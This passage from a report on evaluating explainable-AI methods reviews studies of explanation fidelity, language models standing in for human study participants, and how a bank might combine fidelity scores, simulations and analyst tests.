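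Each of the 200 participants saw one version. They predicted the AI's label for 20 charts with feedback, then for another 20 without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Performance fell significantly when correctness dropped from 100% to 70% or 55%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data are consistent with either no loss or a loss of almost 15 points. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, but people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their performance could not fall much further.

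People given fully correct heatmaps fell into two groups that the averages don't show. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Badly wrong explanations therefore prevented people from learning how the AI worked, though correct ones did not ensure that they learned it. Yet 40% of people at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness.

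This supports rejecting explanations with clearly low fidelity, but it gives no reason to prefer an explanation that scores 95% to one that scores 90%. The percentages also can't be used as thresholds for other scores, because Baer and colleagues defined correctness by the position of a highlighted region, and most fidelity scores measure something else. They also didn't test decisions. Participants predicted the output of a model that was always right, so they never had to notice a mistake.

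### Language models as simulated reviewers

A simulated reviewer is a language model that takes the place of a study participant. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated one study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), GPT-4 predicted with 63% accuracy which of three levels people's average rating would fall into, compared with 33% for guessing.

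Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley proposed a general method in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026) and tested it with 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The task closest to a bank's was deciding whether a person earns more than $50,000. They told each model to act as a participant in a study of reliance on AI. They gave it five examples of people with known incomes, then the facts about a new person, and asked it to reason step by step and choose an answer. Each model judged each of 416 cases under three conditions: with no AI advice; with an AI prediction and feature weights from LIME, written out as numbers; and with the prediction and two similar people, including their true incomes.

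The researchers then compared the order of the conditions with the order in an earlier experiment on people. They did the same for four other kinds of task:

| Task | Human result to reproduce | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judging incomes with AI help | Similar cases did best, then no AI, then feature weights | 0.67 |
| Learning a rule from examples | Counterfactuals did best, then causal explanations, then none | 0.71 |
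| Improving a model's training data | Information on both data and model did best, then data only, then model only | 0.57 |
| Deciding whether to see a film | The order of six explanations by how much people wanted to see it | 0.76 |
| Acting on advice after a loan refusal | People were less willing to make larger changes | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These figures make the models look closer to human results than they are, because the first three tasks have only three conditions each. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means that the model swapped two neighbouring conditions, and a random order scores 0.5 or more half the time. On the income task, four of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine swapped a neighbouring pair.

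The human rankings are also uncertain, because some of the differences behind them were not statistically significant. The income task also had no condition that showed a prediction without an explanation, so its results can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

### Where simulated reviewers go wrong

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. Let h be the average human result with an explanation and e the simulated reviewers' error, so that their average is h + e. The order of explanations A and B is certain to survive if:

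|e(A) − e(B)| < |h(A) − h(B)|

In the earlier test, people were right 82% of the time with A and 84% with B. If simulated reviewers score 9 points too high with A and 8 too high with B, they get 91% and 92%, and B still leads. If they score 11 points too high with A instead, they get 93% with it, and A leads. Errors of this size would not reverse the order if the human scores differed by 20 points. In 26 comparisons from four of the human studies, more models tended to reproduce the human order when the human difference was larger. But when a bank has to choose between two competent explanations, the difference is usually small.

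Running the model hundreds of times gives a precise estimate of how it answers, but doesn't change how much its answers differ from people's.

Two tasks caused particular trouble. In one, the models inferred people's professions from short biographies so well unaided that explanations could hardly improve their performance. This problem may get worse with stronger models, since a reviewer who already knows the answer is a poor substitute for one who needs the explanation. In the other task, improving training data, two recent Claude models had correlations of −0.5. Of 420 responses checked, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt, and 16% misread or ignored the results of earlier attempts.

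Simulated reviewers are also poor at predicting how often people rely on an AI. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models in place of people to repeat an experiment in which 50 participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty. The participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. When the wording was confident, people relied on the AI 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject. Mistral Small, the model with the smallest average error, did so 33% to 53% of the time.

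The model's rates still had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the human rates, largely because both people and the model relied more on confident answers. But it predicted differences in reliance between subjects, such as mathematics and law, with an average error of 8.3 points, when assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. For now, a bank might learn from a simulation which wording raises reliance, but not how many wrong fraud scores its analysts would accept, a number it needs to calculate expected cost.

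Simulated reviewers can miss the same problems that people miss when rating explanations. In the film study, the 216 human participants gave the highest average rating to explanations written without any information about the viewer's history or how the recommender worked, so the language model that wrote them had to invent its reasons. The 14 models that acted as raters gave higher ratings to explanations based on the viewer's real history, though the top four versions were rated similarly within each group. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect false content. Both also gave higher ratings to longer and harder texts. People disagreed with one another much more than the models did, so a simulated panel would understate how much human reviewers differ.

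### Dividing the work

The bank's first step is to use several fidelity scores to reject explanations that misdescribe the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) warns that without this check, a later test on people might measure only a placebo effect. Stability and sparsity can show where to look for problems, but they are weak grounds for rejection. If a small change in the payment changes the list, the model's reasoning may really have changed, and people may want more detail than the sparsest explanation gives.

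A simulated reviewer could then narrow twenty layouts to three for the analysts to test, but only if it has already matched human results on that task. To check this, the bank would run the simulation on payments and explanations that its analysts have already tested, and compare its accuracy with theirs, separately for right and wrong fraud scores. Matching the analysts' ranking of three explanations once is not enough, since a random ranking would match one time in six. The bank should repeat the check whenever it changes the language model or the kind of explanation. It should also have the analysts test one or two layouts that the simulation screened out, because otherwise it would never discover if one of them was good.

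Neither experiment with professional fraud analysts reliably ranked the explanation methods, so fraud review doesn't yet have a human ranking to test a simulated reviewer against.
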